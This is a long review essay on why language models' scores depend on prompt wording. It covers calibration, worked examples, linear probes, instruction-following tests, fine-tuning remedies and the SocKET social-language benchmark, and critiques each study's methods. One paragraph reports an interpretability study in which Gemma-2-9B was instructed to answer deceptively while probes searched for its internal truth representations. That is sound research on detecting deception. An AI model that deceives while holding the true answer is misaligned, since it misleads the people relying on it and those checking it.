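A label with a probability of 0.0003 still beats one with 0.00001 by 30 to 1, and a small rewording would probably not reverse their order. On AG News, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the four labels average probabilities of 0.00005 to 0.00025 under bare prompts, yet it was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

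Label probability is still useful for choosing between prompts of the same kind. For every model, task and kind of prompt, the prompts with above-average label probabilities were more accurate than the rest. But label probability is a poor way to compare prompts of different kinds. On AG News, full instructions made the labels several hundred times more probable but lowered accuracy, which suggests that the instructions helped the model give the right form of answer but not choose the correct label.

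### Calibration, examples and chat tags

If a prompt favors one label whatever the input, a tester can measure the bias and remove it. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two labelled reviews, one positive and one negative, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 0.5, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 0.618. Calibration corrects for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative". Calibration gives "Positive" a score of 0.58/0.618, or 0.94, and "Negative" a score of 0.42/0.382, or 1.10, so the answer becomes "Negative". Calibration raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

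The method helped less consistently in Pecher and colleagues' experiments, which used an empty string instead of "N/A". It raised the base LLaMA-3.1-8B's score from 69.2% to 70.3% on SST2 with bare prompts, but lowered it from 62.9% to 54.9% on AG News with full ones. One possible reason is that "empty" inputs can introduce a bias of their own, as *Batch Calibration* (2023) found. For example, when the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, putting "N/A" in both slots makes them match, which biases the model towards answering yes.

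Adding worked examples to a prompt requires no access to the model's probabilities. Pecher and colleagues added two per label, which made four for SST2 and eight for the other tasks. With bare prompts, the examples raised the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B from 84.8% to 95.1% on SST2 and cut the deviation from 4.0 to 0.4 points. On AG News, the same model scored 89.2% with bare prompts and examples, compared with 70.4% with full instructions and no examples.

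The base models were less predictable. Examples raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's average on SST2 to 75.1% but increased its deviation from 7.3 to 20.0 points, and LLaMA-3.2-3B dropped from 82.6% to 56.6%. Zhao and colleagues had seen similar swings in a small version of GPT-3, which tended to repeat the label that appeared most often or last in the examples. Reordering four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

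The results of adding examples to the full prompts look wrong for SST2 and AG News, because almost nothing changed. The base LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 62.85% on AG News with or without the examples, and its average probability for "negative" on SST2 went from 0.2279 to 0.2275. Several extra reviews or news items should change a model's output more than that, so the examples may never have reached the model in those runs. This weakens Pecher and colleagues' advice to combine full instructions with examples, but it doesn't affect the results for bare prompts.

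On bare MMLU prompts, chat tags raised the tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on generated answers from 39.2% to 68.6%, but lowered its label-probability score from 51.2% to 47.8%. The tags probably led the model to open with a phrase such as "The correct answer is" instead of a letter.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train, without changing the language model, to predict the correct label from those numbers. For a hidden state $h$, the probe computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ and, when there are two labels, chooses one if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative.

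Pecher and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and prompt, using as many labelled items as the test set contains. In the middle layers, the probes did nearly as well with bare prompts as with worked examples. Full instructions gave only a slight advantage, except on MMLU with LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the advantage was large. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell close to chance in the last layers. Pecher and colleagues concluded that the models could solve the task internally with any of the prompts, and that underspecification harmed performance in the final layers.

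The final-layer result is hard to accept as it stands, because the model's own output step works much like a linear probe. It computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the last hidden state, so the difference between two labels is

$$z_{\text{positive}} - z_{\text{negative}} = (u_{\text{positive}} - u_{\text{negative}}) \cdot h$$

where each $u$ is the list of weights for that token. This built-in classifier gets 85.4% on SST2 under full instructions. A well-trained probe that reads the same hidden state should do about as well, so a score near chance points to a problem with the probe or with the activations it received. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the general warning that a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing. Probes can also succeed at the very end of a model. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a final-layer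 probe found the right answer in 73.9% of cases where the model had just given a wrong one, on a task where guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

### Whether the model knew

A successful probe is also imperfect evidence of what a model knows. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe may detect something that only correlates with the right answer, and later layers may never use what it detects. Because a probe is trained on labels, it may also learn to do the task itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover correct sums when the model's answer was wrong, and asked whether they were reading the sum from the model or had learned to add the numbers themselves. The SST2 sentiment probes raise a similar doubt because they already did well in the early layers, where words like "dull" and "superb" may be enough to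 separate most reviews.

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its hidden state, researchers have to change that state and see how the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with a truth probe and then by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

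Removing features that were on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, at 12.2% against 8.5%. So the probe relied partly on features the model used and partly on features that made little difference to the model's answers.

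Other experiments add support for the idea of hidden knowledge. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe on a 14-billion-parameter model answered every item in a grammar test correctly, while the model itself got 79.2%. That gap alone is open to the same objections. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) went further by strengthening the internal support for answers that a model could be shown to encode but had not chosen. This corrected most of the failures in most of the models.

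LLaMA-3.1-8B labels far more of the film reviews correctly once the prompt states what the labels are. That instruction contains no information about any particular film, so it can hardly have taught the model which reviews are favorable. Most of the ability must have been there already, and this improvement is better evidence of it than the probes are. The probes also suggest where in the network a bare prompt causes trouble, but this is much less certain.

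### Another explanation of prompt sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, locate the trouble earlier in the network. They compared the hidden states that a model produces for two prompts with the same meaning. If $\Delta h$ is the difference between the two states and $\pi(y)$ the probability of the correct answer, then for small differences

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

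The first factor on the right is how steeply the answer's log probability changes as the hidden state changes, and the second is the distance between the two states. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The steepness fell, but the product still rose. In an image classifier, the representations of pictures of the same kind moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu argue that language models are sensitive to wording because they don't bring the representations of prompts with the same meaning closer together in this way.

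They also tested the idea by replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through processing, then letting the model finish. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability was 2.49 without the swap, or about a twelvefold difference in probability. The gap fell to 1.66 when they made the swap a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at the halfway point, and 0.73, or about a twofold difference, at three-quarters.

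This confirms that differences in wording reach the output through the hidden states, which is unsurprising because the model is partly processing the second prompt after the swap. The later the swap, the less opportunity there is for the two runs to diverge again. The distances for the language models are also not directly comparable with those for the image classifier. Liu and Chu scaled all the image vectors to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they did not do so for the language models, and part of the growth may simply reflect longer vectors. The formula also gives only an upper limit and holds only for small differences.

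The drift that Liu and Chu measured is consistent with the similar probe scores that Pecher and colleagues found. Each prompt had its own probe, so two prompts could produce very different hidden states and the probes could still be equally accurate. A stricter test would train a probe on the hidden states from one prompt and apply it to those from another.

Liu and Chu also found that in nine of eleven models, the template explained more of the variation in the output scores than the question did. This variation doesn't necessarily change the model's answers, since a template could raise the scores of A, B, C and D equally. Only some of their twelve templates include an instruction to reply with a letter, so underspecification may account for part of the effect they were trying to explain.

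### What carries over to current models

Pecher and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters, and Liu and Chu tested models with at most 4 billion. The scores of stronger models that reason before they answer can vary much less with the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three kinds of prompt: a one-line request, a detailed method with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Scores this close to the maximum left little room for a prompt to help. Even in the shortest prompt, Ku stated that this was a test question and asked for the answer, so the task was better specified than in most of the bare MMLU prompts.

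Damaged text still causes errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that kept the questions answerable, and recorded the drop in accuracy from the most harmful change of each type. Averaged over the types, the drop was 11.5 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 5.1 for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to minimal, and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Stray characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by 21.6 points and GPT-5's by only 0.8. Typos and spacing errors inside the text lowered the two models' accuracy by almost the same amount, 9.4 and 9.3 points.

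Those prompts all asked for an answer letter, so they tested newer models on messy requests but not on prompts that contain no request.

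## Whether instruction tuning makes models follow the meaning of an instruction

Full instructions usually raise a model's score, but the model may be responding to familiar words as it learned to in training, rather than to what the instruction means. To test this, researchers have given models instructions that describe the wrong task, use phrasings missing from the training data, or ask for something other than the usual answer.

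### High scores with the wrong instruction

Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran an early test in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They used natural language inference, a task in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. For example, "Rosa sold her bakery in May" implies "Rosa once owned a bakery". Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompt templates of five kinds.

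| Kind of template | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? |
| Moderately misleading | {premise} Can that be paraphrased as: "{hypothesis}"? |
| Extremely misleading | {premise} is this a sports news? {hypothesis} |
| Irrelevant | {premise} (a remark about boiling fish flakes for stock) {hypothesis} |
| Null | {premise} {hypothesis} |

Webson and Pavlick checked 30 training items by hand and found that the premise implied the hypothesis in 17, but the hypothesis paraphrased the premise in only one. Someone who followed the paraphrase template literally would answer yes to that one and no to the rest, scoring only about 47%.

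The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They included T0 and T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets. Neither model had been trained on this task. Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned most of the models on 4 to 256 labelled examples in one template, then tested them on new items in the same template. They gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt instead.

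Every model learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. With 16 examples, GPT-3 did about equally well with every kind of template except the null ones, with which it did far worse. Some models learned more slowly with misleading templates, but there was no consistent pattern.

These results are weaker evidence than they may seem that models don't understand instructions. The labels were always based on correct inference, whatever the template asked. A model that understood the question about sports news and answered it would have been marked wrong, so training would have taught it to ignore the question.

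The zero-shot results avoid this problem. Without examples, only the T0 models did much better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did no better with instructive templates than with misleading ones. T0++ was the only model that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other kind, but it still did well with some of the bad ones. It scored 78% when the words between the two sentences were "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with "Are we justified in saying". All the sentences in the test are grammatical, so a model that answered the question as asked would always say yes and score 52.7%.

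T0++ did just as well with a wrong instruction, so its 78% under the proper one is poor evidence that it used that instruction. But this doesn't show that T0++ couldn't understand the question about grammar. Two sentences and a choice between yes and no already suggest some kind of comparison, and T0's training included other tasks with that layout, such as spotting paraphrases. Webson and Pavlick distinguish a lack of competence from a lack of compliance, where a model understands an instruction but does something else. Different kinds of template gave different results, so they could rule out the simplest form of noncompliance, in which models ignore the template altogether, but not other forms.

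The models responded to the meaning of "yes" and "no", and the choice of answer words mattered more than the rest of the template. After ALBERT had trained on 32 examples, labeling implied hypotheses "no" and all others "yes" lowered its median accuracy by 22.2 points. The smaller T0 learned much faster from a template that asked whether the paragraph started with "the", with "yes" and "no" as the labels, than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog" as the labels.

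### Unfamiliar instructions and familiar words

If instruction tuning taught models to follow an instruction's meaning, they should perform as well with a new phrasing as with one from the training data. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had 36 graduate students write new instructions for MMLU and for a varied set of tasks from the BIG-bench Lite benchmark. The researchers compared these with instructions of the same type from each model's training data.

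All five models did worse on average with the new instructions, by 2.2 to 5.6 points. The paper's text puts the average loss above five points, but its detailed results average 3.8. Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA, fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on tasks with several categories, while four of the five models changed by less than a point on MMLU. The students' MMLU instructions were probably closer to those in the training data, since they produced more similar internal representations in the model. The loss did not clearly shrink with model size in Flan-T5, a family of models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters trained on a larger version of FLAN's templates.

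Sun and colleagues also found that, over seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better with familiar instructions for the wrong task than with unfamiliar instructions for the right one. The wrong instructions still specified the right form of answer, such as a choice among categories, so the model may have taken the form from the instruction and worked out the task from the input. The instructions also differed in more than familiarity, because the familiar instructions suited many tasks, whereas the students wrote most of the unfamiliar ones for one particular task.

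Single words can have a similar effect. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added a phrase that should change nothing, as in "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". They replaced "unrelated" with synonyms and "text" with eight nouns characteristic of FLAN's templates, such as "questions", "summaries" and "hypotheses". They tested the resulting 80 versions on three models tuned on those templates.

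On MMLU, the average loss was 0.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 5.6 for the 11-billion one and 16.1 for the 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2. FLAN-UL2 lost 35.1 points with the word "questions" but only 1.2 with "answers". Nouns less characteristic of the templates usually lowered scores only slightly. "Messages" and "opinions" each lowered them by less than a point, although "terms" lowered them by 14.8.

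The scoring rule required an exact match, which helps explain the largest losses. With "questions" in the instruction, FLAN-UL2 scored about 18% on four-option items, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often wrote something other than an option letter. Suzuki and colleagues saw a similar mistake in a sports task, where the 11-billion-parameter model often answered yes-or-no questions with an option number such as "(II)". Those questions contain the word "plausible", which also appears in the FLAN template for a multiple-choice task. Here the superfluous phrase raised the score because the model replied with yes or no more often. In both cases, the wording seems to have affected the form of the answer more than the model's knowledge.

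### Instructions that conflict with the usual task

In all these tests, the right answer is the same whether or not the model follows the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, instead gave models each item twice, with instructions that called for different answers. This is one of their pairs for sentiment classification:

```
Standard:
Classify the sentiment of the following text correctly.

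Conflicting:
Classify the sentiment of the following text, then return the
opposite sentiment.
```

For multiple-choice questions, the conflicting instruction asked for a wrong option, and for arithmetic problems it asked for twice the correct answer. Each task had three wordings of each instruction. The main measure is the failure rate. If $y$ is the true answer, and $\hat{y}^{s}$ and $\hat{y}^{c}$ are the model's answers under the standard and conflicting instructions, then

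$$\text{failure rate} = P(\hat{y}^{c} = y \mid \hat{y}^{s} = y)$$

It counts only items the model got right under the standard instruction, so a model cannot appear to follow instructions merely because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The table gives results, in percent, for five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on one dataset of each type.

| Parameters | Reading test: accuracy | Failure rate | Film reviews: accuracy | Failure rate | Arithmetic: accuracy | Failure rate |
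|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 | 93.6 | 8.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 81.1 | 98.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 90.6 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 36.8 | 48.3 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 92.8 | 25.1 | 90.4 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 95.0 | 4.2 | 92.0 | 8.6 | 97.0 | 17.7 |

The two smallest models could classify film reviews and answer reading questions, but they nearly always kept giving the true answer when instructed not to. The largest model usually followed the instruction. The arithmetic figures are harder to interpret. The smallest model's failure rate is based on only about 16 of the 180 problems, because it solved so few, and any wrong number counts as a success even if it isn't double the correct answer.

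For the mid-sized models, the wording of the conflicting instruction could determine the result. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points over the three wordings. A standard deviation that large is possible only if the model followed one wording more than 90% of the time and failed to follow another more than 80% of the time, so the average doesn't describe its behavior on either one.

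Farajidizaji and Raina turned off the models' reasoning mode and used label-probability scoring for the reading and sentiment tasks. To return the opposite sentiment, a model had to work out the true label and reverse it without writing out any steps. Some small models may have interpreted the request correctly but been unable to do both steps at once. This wouldn't fully explain failure rates above 90%, since choosing between two labels at random would fail only 50% of the time. The smallest models clearly favored the true label.

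### What further training does

Developers often fine-tune a model on one task with one fixed instruction. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured how this affects a model's sensitivity to prompt wording. Choi trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models to rank passages by whether they answered a search query, using either a short instruction or a long one that defined relevance in detail. Choi then tested the models with ten other wordings, such as "Does the passage answer the query? Respond with 'Relevant' or 'Irrelevant'."

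The table shows the standard deviation across the ten wordings, in points on a 100-point measure of how well the model orders its top ten passages.

| Model | Before training | After training on the short instruction | After training on the long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |

Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models, although they were trained on only one wording. Training helped most where the models had scored lowest. The smallest model's scores ranged from 20.0 to 47.5 depending on the wording before training, and from 48.0 to 55.5 after training on the short instruction.

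The 8-billion-parameter model started out less sensitive, and neither of its changes was statistically significant. But the difference between its two training instructions was reliable, and the long one left it more sensitive. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, which could be chance, and Mistral-7B showed none. Choi could not tell which property of the instructions was responsible, because the long one was also more explicit.

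On a second task, judging whether products matched a search, the measured effect of training depended on the scoring method. When Qwen3-8B wrote its answers, the standard deviation rose after training from 1.21 points to 1.41 or 1.71, depending on the training instruction. With label-probability scoring, it either fell from 1.36 to 1.19 or rose slightly to 1.38. Unreadable answers don't explain the discrepancy, because the model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time. But the changes were at most half a point, so chance might explain it.

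*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies for sensitivity to prompt format on 52 tasks and eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The study varied separators, capitalization and option numbering, much as Sclar and colleagues had. The baseline was a prompt with two worked examples.

Batch calibration did best. Like Zhao and colleagues' calibration, it corrects a prompt's bias towards one label, but it estimates the bias from a batch of real items instead of a placeholder such as "N/A". It raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread between formats on six. However, it assumes that the labels are about equally common. When the researchers made one label account for 90% of the items, batch calibration's results worsened more than any other method's, because it treated the label's real frequency as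 bias.

Fine-tuning on examples in varied formats raised accuracy much more but reduced the spread significantly on only one model. This seems to conflict with Choi's results, but Choi's baseline models had seen no examples, while the baseline here had two, which can clarify the task by themselves. Another difference is that Choi varied the wording of the prompts, while Seleznyov and colleagues varied the layout.

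Another approach is to train a model to give similar outputs for different phrasings. Sun and colleagues did this without changing the model's weights. They added a few vectors in front of the instruction and trained them to bring the output probabilities for a paraphrase closer to those for the original instruction. On the BIG-bench tasks, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar instructions shrank from 4.7 to 1.3 points for Alpaca-7B and from 4.2 to 2.2 for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5.

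Later attempts at consistency training were less successful. When Seleznyov and colleagues added a penalty for inconsistent outputs to their fine-tuning, accuracy fell and the spread grew in every model they report. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), tested a similar penalty on four models. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the penalty gave the steadiest answers of any method, but on Qwen3-0.6B it did worse than training on a single template. On the LLaMA models, it made outputs more consistent for the tasks and templates used in training, but not for new ones.

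Larger models' scores varied much less between prompt formats, even without any remedy. On ten of the tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues measured an average spread of 3.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some tasks still had spreads of 8 to 10 points in the larger models. Asking each question in several formats and taking the most common answer cut the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. This method doesn't require access to a model's weights or probabilities, but each extra format requires another query.

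### Templates that fail on different examples

Most of these measures compare average scores, which can hide changes in individual answers. Sadrieh therefore examined how templates interact with examples. The simplest case has two templates and two examples:

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | right | wrong |
| Example 2 | wrong | right |

Both templates have an accuracy of 50%, but each fails on the cases where the other succeeds, so choosing one over the other wouldn't improve overall accuracy.

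Sadrieh measures this with two gaps. The global gap, $G$, is the difference in average score between the best and worst templates for a dataset. The local gap, $L$, is the difference between the best and worst results on a single example, averaged over all the examples. The interaction fraction is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{G}{L}$$

In the table, $G$ is 0 and $L$ is 1, so the fraction is 1. If template A were right on both examples and template B wrong on both, $G$ and $L$ would both be 1 and the fraction would be 0.

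Across eleven test datasets and four models, the fraction averaged 54%, so comparing the best and worst templates would miss more than half of the variability on individual examples. The fraction was highest, above 70%, on a difficult inference benchmark and on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few templates did badly on almost every example.

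The 54% is a ratio of gaps, and it doesn't mean each example has a template that suits it. Some datasets have 15 templates, and one stray answer among them is enough to make an example's local gap as large as possible. A model that answers hard questions haphazardly will therefore have a high interaction fraction.

### Merging the updates from different phrasings

Sadrieh then looked for a cause in the training. For each training example, the training program calculates a gradient, which specifies an increase or decrease for every parameter in the network. If the same example appears in several phrasings, each phrasing produces its own gradient, and the usual method averages them.

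In LLaMA-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings produced updates in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging reduced the size of the updates by about a fifth. The 57% overstates the disagreement, because a single phrasing that differs from the rest counts as a conflict. If the directions were random, about 94% of parameters would have a conflict among five phrasings, so the updates agreed much more often than chance would predict.

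The thesis adapts a method called TIES, which other researchers had developed for combining separately trained models. It has three steps:

1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20% of its proposed changes to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining proposals and take the sign of the total as the direction of the update.
3. Average only the proposals that point in that direction.

Suppose four phrasings give changes of +0.60, +0.40, −0.30 and +0.01 to one parameter. Ordinary averaging gives +0.18. If the first step sets the +0.01 to zero, the others add up to +0.70, so the direction is positive. The method then drops the −0.30 and averages +0.60 and +0.40, which gives an update of +0.50.

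Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on different tasks. The main score measured how much of the reference answer's wording appeared, in order, in the model's written answer. The variance below is how much that score changed across templates on a typical example, counting only examples the model could answer under at least one template. The last column shows the same variance under label-probability scoring.

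| Model | Updates | Average score | Variance, written answers | Variance, label probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | averaged | 50.4 | 0.119 | 0.170 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | merged | 50.0 | 0.067 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | averaged | 54.7 | 0.111 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | merged | 54.1 | 0.056 | 0.063 |

For written answers, merging cut the variance by 44% in one model and 50% in the other, while barely lowering the average score. With label-probability scoring, the reductions were only 11% and 2%. Sadrieh argues that ranking a fixed list of options can hide instability. The contrast also suggests that merging steadied the models' written answers more than it changed which option they gave the highest probability.

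A model can give the same answer under every template and still be wrong. Sadrieh examined six examples on which LLaMA-3.2-1B was especially unstable after training on a random mix of templates. The version with merged updates gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but one of those answers was wrong. Such an example no longer adds to the measured variance, so a method can lower its variance partly by making unstable answers consistently wrong. Average scores barely changed, which suggests that this was not the main effect.

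Merging helped less, or not at all, in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh had trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, merging lowered the variance from 0.034 to 0.026, but the consistency penalty lowered it to 0.022. In Qwen3-8B, merging did not help. The thesis suggests that updates to LoRA's added weights can't be combined one parameter at a time in this way. Both models also started out much steadier than the small ones.

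Merging did little to improve scores under templates that worked poorly across a whole dataset. With merged updates, LLaMA-3.2-1B still averaged 59.4 under the best template for each dataset and 30.4 under the worst.

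## A benchmark of 58 social language tasks

Deciding whether a remark is condescending, sarcastic or polite takes knowledge of how people treat one another, which tests based on film reviews or exam questions hardly measure. In *Do LLMs Understand Social Knowledge?*, Choi, Pei and colleagues (2023) combined existing tests of this kind into SocKET, a benchmark of 58 tasks from 35 English-language datasets. Most of the models they prompted scored near chance, while much smaller models fine-tuned on each task did far better. They concluded that prompting alone does not draw out correct social knowledge. The models are now old, but the results show that a model can score low for many reasons besides missing knowledge.

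### One question per task

SocKET has five categories. Offensiveness is the largest, with 24 tasks on topics such as insults, threats and hate speech. Sentiment and emotion has 13 tasks, and trustworthiness, which covers lies, rumors, bragging and propaganda, has 10. The social factors category has six tasks on politeness, empathy, intimacy and complaints, and the remaining five tasks are on humor and sarcasm. In 44 of the tasks, the model chooses a label. In seven it gives a rating, in four it compares two texts, and in three it marks the part of a text that has some property.

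Choi and colleagues wrote one template for each task by hand. These are for a classification, a pair comparison and a span task:

```
For the sentence: "{text}", is it ironic?
Options: No, Yes

For the quote "{text_a}" and its context "{text_b}",
is the quote condescending?
Options: No, Yes

In the sentence: "{text}", which part of it can be
identified as toxic?
```

Some of the questions are hard to answer without knowing the dataset. In one task, the model must decide whether the writer of a sentence meant to offend, but the prompt asks only whether the sentence is "intentional". Another prompt asks whether a sentence is "inferiority hate" without defining the term. Choi and colleagues did not try other wordings or add definitions, so we can't tell from their scores how much either would have helped.

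### Scores by format and category

For most tasks, the score is macro-F1, and any output without a recognizable answer counts as wrong. For ratings, Choi and colleagues took the correlation $r$ between the model's ratings and the human ones and rescaled it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r + 1}{2}$$

Ratings that have nothing to do with the human ones therefore score 0.5, and a perfect match scores 1.

The paper reports an average of 0.32 for random answers, 0.55 for FLAN-T5-XXL (the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5), 0.56 for GPT-3.5, and 0.73 for DeBERTa, a fine-tuned model with about 100 million parameters. But the random average seems to count random ratings as 0, while the models' averages count worthless ratings as 0.5. If both use 0.5, random answers average about 0.38, and more than half of the 34 prompted models score below that. The table uses this corrected baseline.

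| | Random | FLAN-T5-XXL | GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 58 tasks | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Classification | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Rating | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Pair comparison | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Span marking | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Humor and sarcasm | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Offensiveness | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
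| Sentiment and emotion | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Social factors | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

Prompted models did worst at marking spans. A model scores well only if it chooses the same boundaries as the annotators, and in a phrase like "you pathetic little liar" one annotator might mark a single word and another all four. Training examples show which boundaries a particular group of annotators chose, which a one-sentence question doesn't. The three span tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. DeBERTa scored 0.96 on strong emotion, 0.68 on toxic language and 0.22 on propaganda, whose whole dataset has only 357 items.

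Choi and colleagues describe humor and sarcasm as generally the easiest category and trustworthiness as the hardest. They suggest that humor often comes with cues such as sentiment, while judging trust takes more context. Part of the gap also comes from the propaganda task, which is in the trustworthiness category. Without it, DeBERTa's average in that category would rise from 0.66 to 0.71. Chance scores are also much higher on humor. GPT-3.5 beat chance by 0.14 on humor and by 0.25 on sentiment and emotion, so its high humor score is weak evidence that humor was easy for it. Its smallest gain over chance was on trustworthiness, at 0.10.

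### Invalid answers and wrong answers

A model that writes a paragraph instead of "yes" gets the same score as one that wrongly writes "no". To separate the two, Choi and colleagues measured how often each model gave a valid answer, then scored the model on those items alone. The share of valid answers ranged from 21% for the smallest Cerebras-GPT, a base model, to almost 100% for several instruction-tuned models. In Meta's first LLaMA, it fell from 80% at 7 billion parameters to 53% at 13 billion. The scores on valid answers are not strictly comparable between models, since each model was scored on a different set of items and may have given invalid answers to the harder ones.

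Invalid answers explain little of the gap between the best prompted models and DeBERTa. GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL both gave valid answers 98% of the time and still scored well below it. The main exception is GPT-3.5 on pair comparisons, where a fifth of its answers were invalid.

LLaMA-2-7B-chat gave valid answers 99% of the time but averaged only 0.29, well below chance. A strong preference for one answer could explain this. Suppose 3 of 100 posts contain a threat. Random guessing gets a macro-F1 of about 0.36, but a program that always answers "yes" gets only 0.03. Many of SocKET's offensiveness and trustworthiness tasks have similarly rare labels, and LLaMA-2-7B-chat scored 0.27 and 0.24 in those categories. It was probably answering "yes" too often, a problem that the analysis of valid answers can't reveal. Calibration of the kind Zhao and colleagues used might have raised its score without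 adding any social knowledge.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Within model families, size had a correlation of only 0.27 with score, which could be chance (p = 0.08), and 0.08 with the share of valid answers. But the effect of size on score differed by family, and size helped the models that could already follow instructions. Of the instruction-tuned families, Flan-T5 rose from 0.37 at 80 million parameters to 0.55 at 11 billion, and BLOOMZ rose from 0.40 to 0.48. BLOOM, the base version of BLOOMZ, fell from 0.37 at 3 billion parameters to 0.28 at 7 billion, although about 90% of its answers were valid at both sizes.

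### Whether the models lacked the knowledge

DeBERTa had a large advantage over the prompted models. Choi and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for training, so for sarcasm it was trained on about 257,000 labelled comments, while a prompted model was given one question and no examples. A model trained on these labels learns social knowledge, but it also learns the annotators' habits. Two of SocKET's datasets use the same question, "is it offensive?", although different annotators labelled them. If one group marks all swearing as offensive and the other marks only insults aimed at someone, no single answer to "That was a damn good film" matches both groups' labels. A fine-tuned model can learn each group's rule, but a prompted model has no information about which rule to apply.

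Some fine-tuned scores may also be too high. DeBERTa scored 0.98 at deciding which of two edited news headlines is funnier, which is surprisingly high for a matter of taste. Choi and colleagues merged and reshuffled any dataset that was not already split in the proportions they wanted. If several pairs share a headline, some pairs in the test set may closely resemble pairs in the training set.

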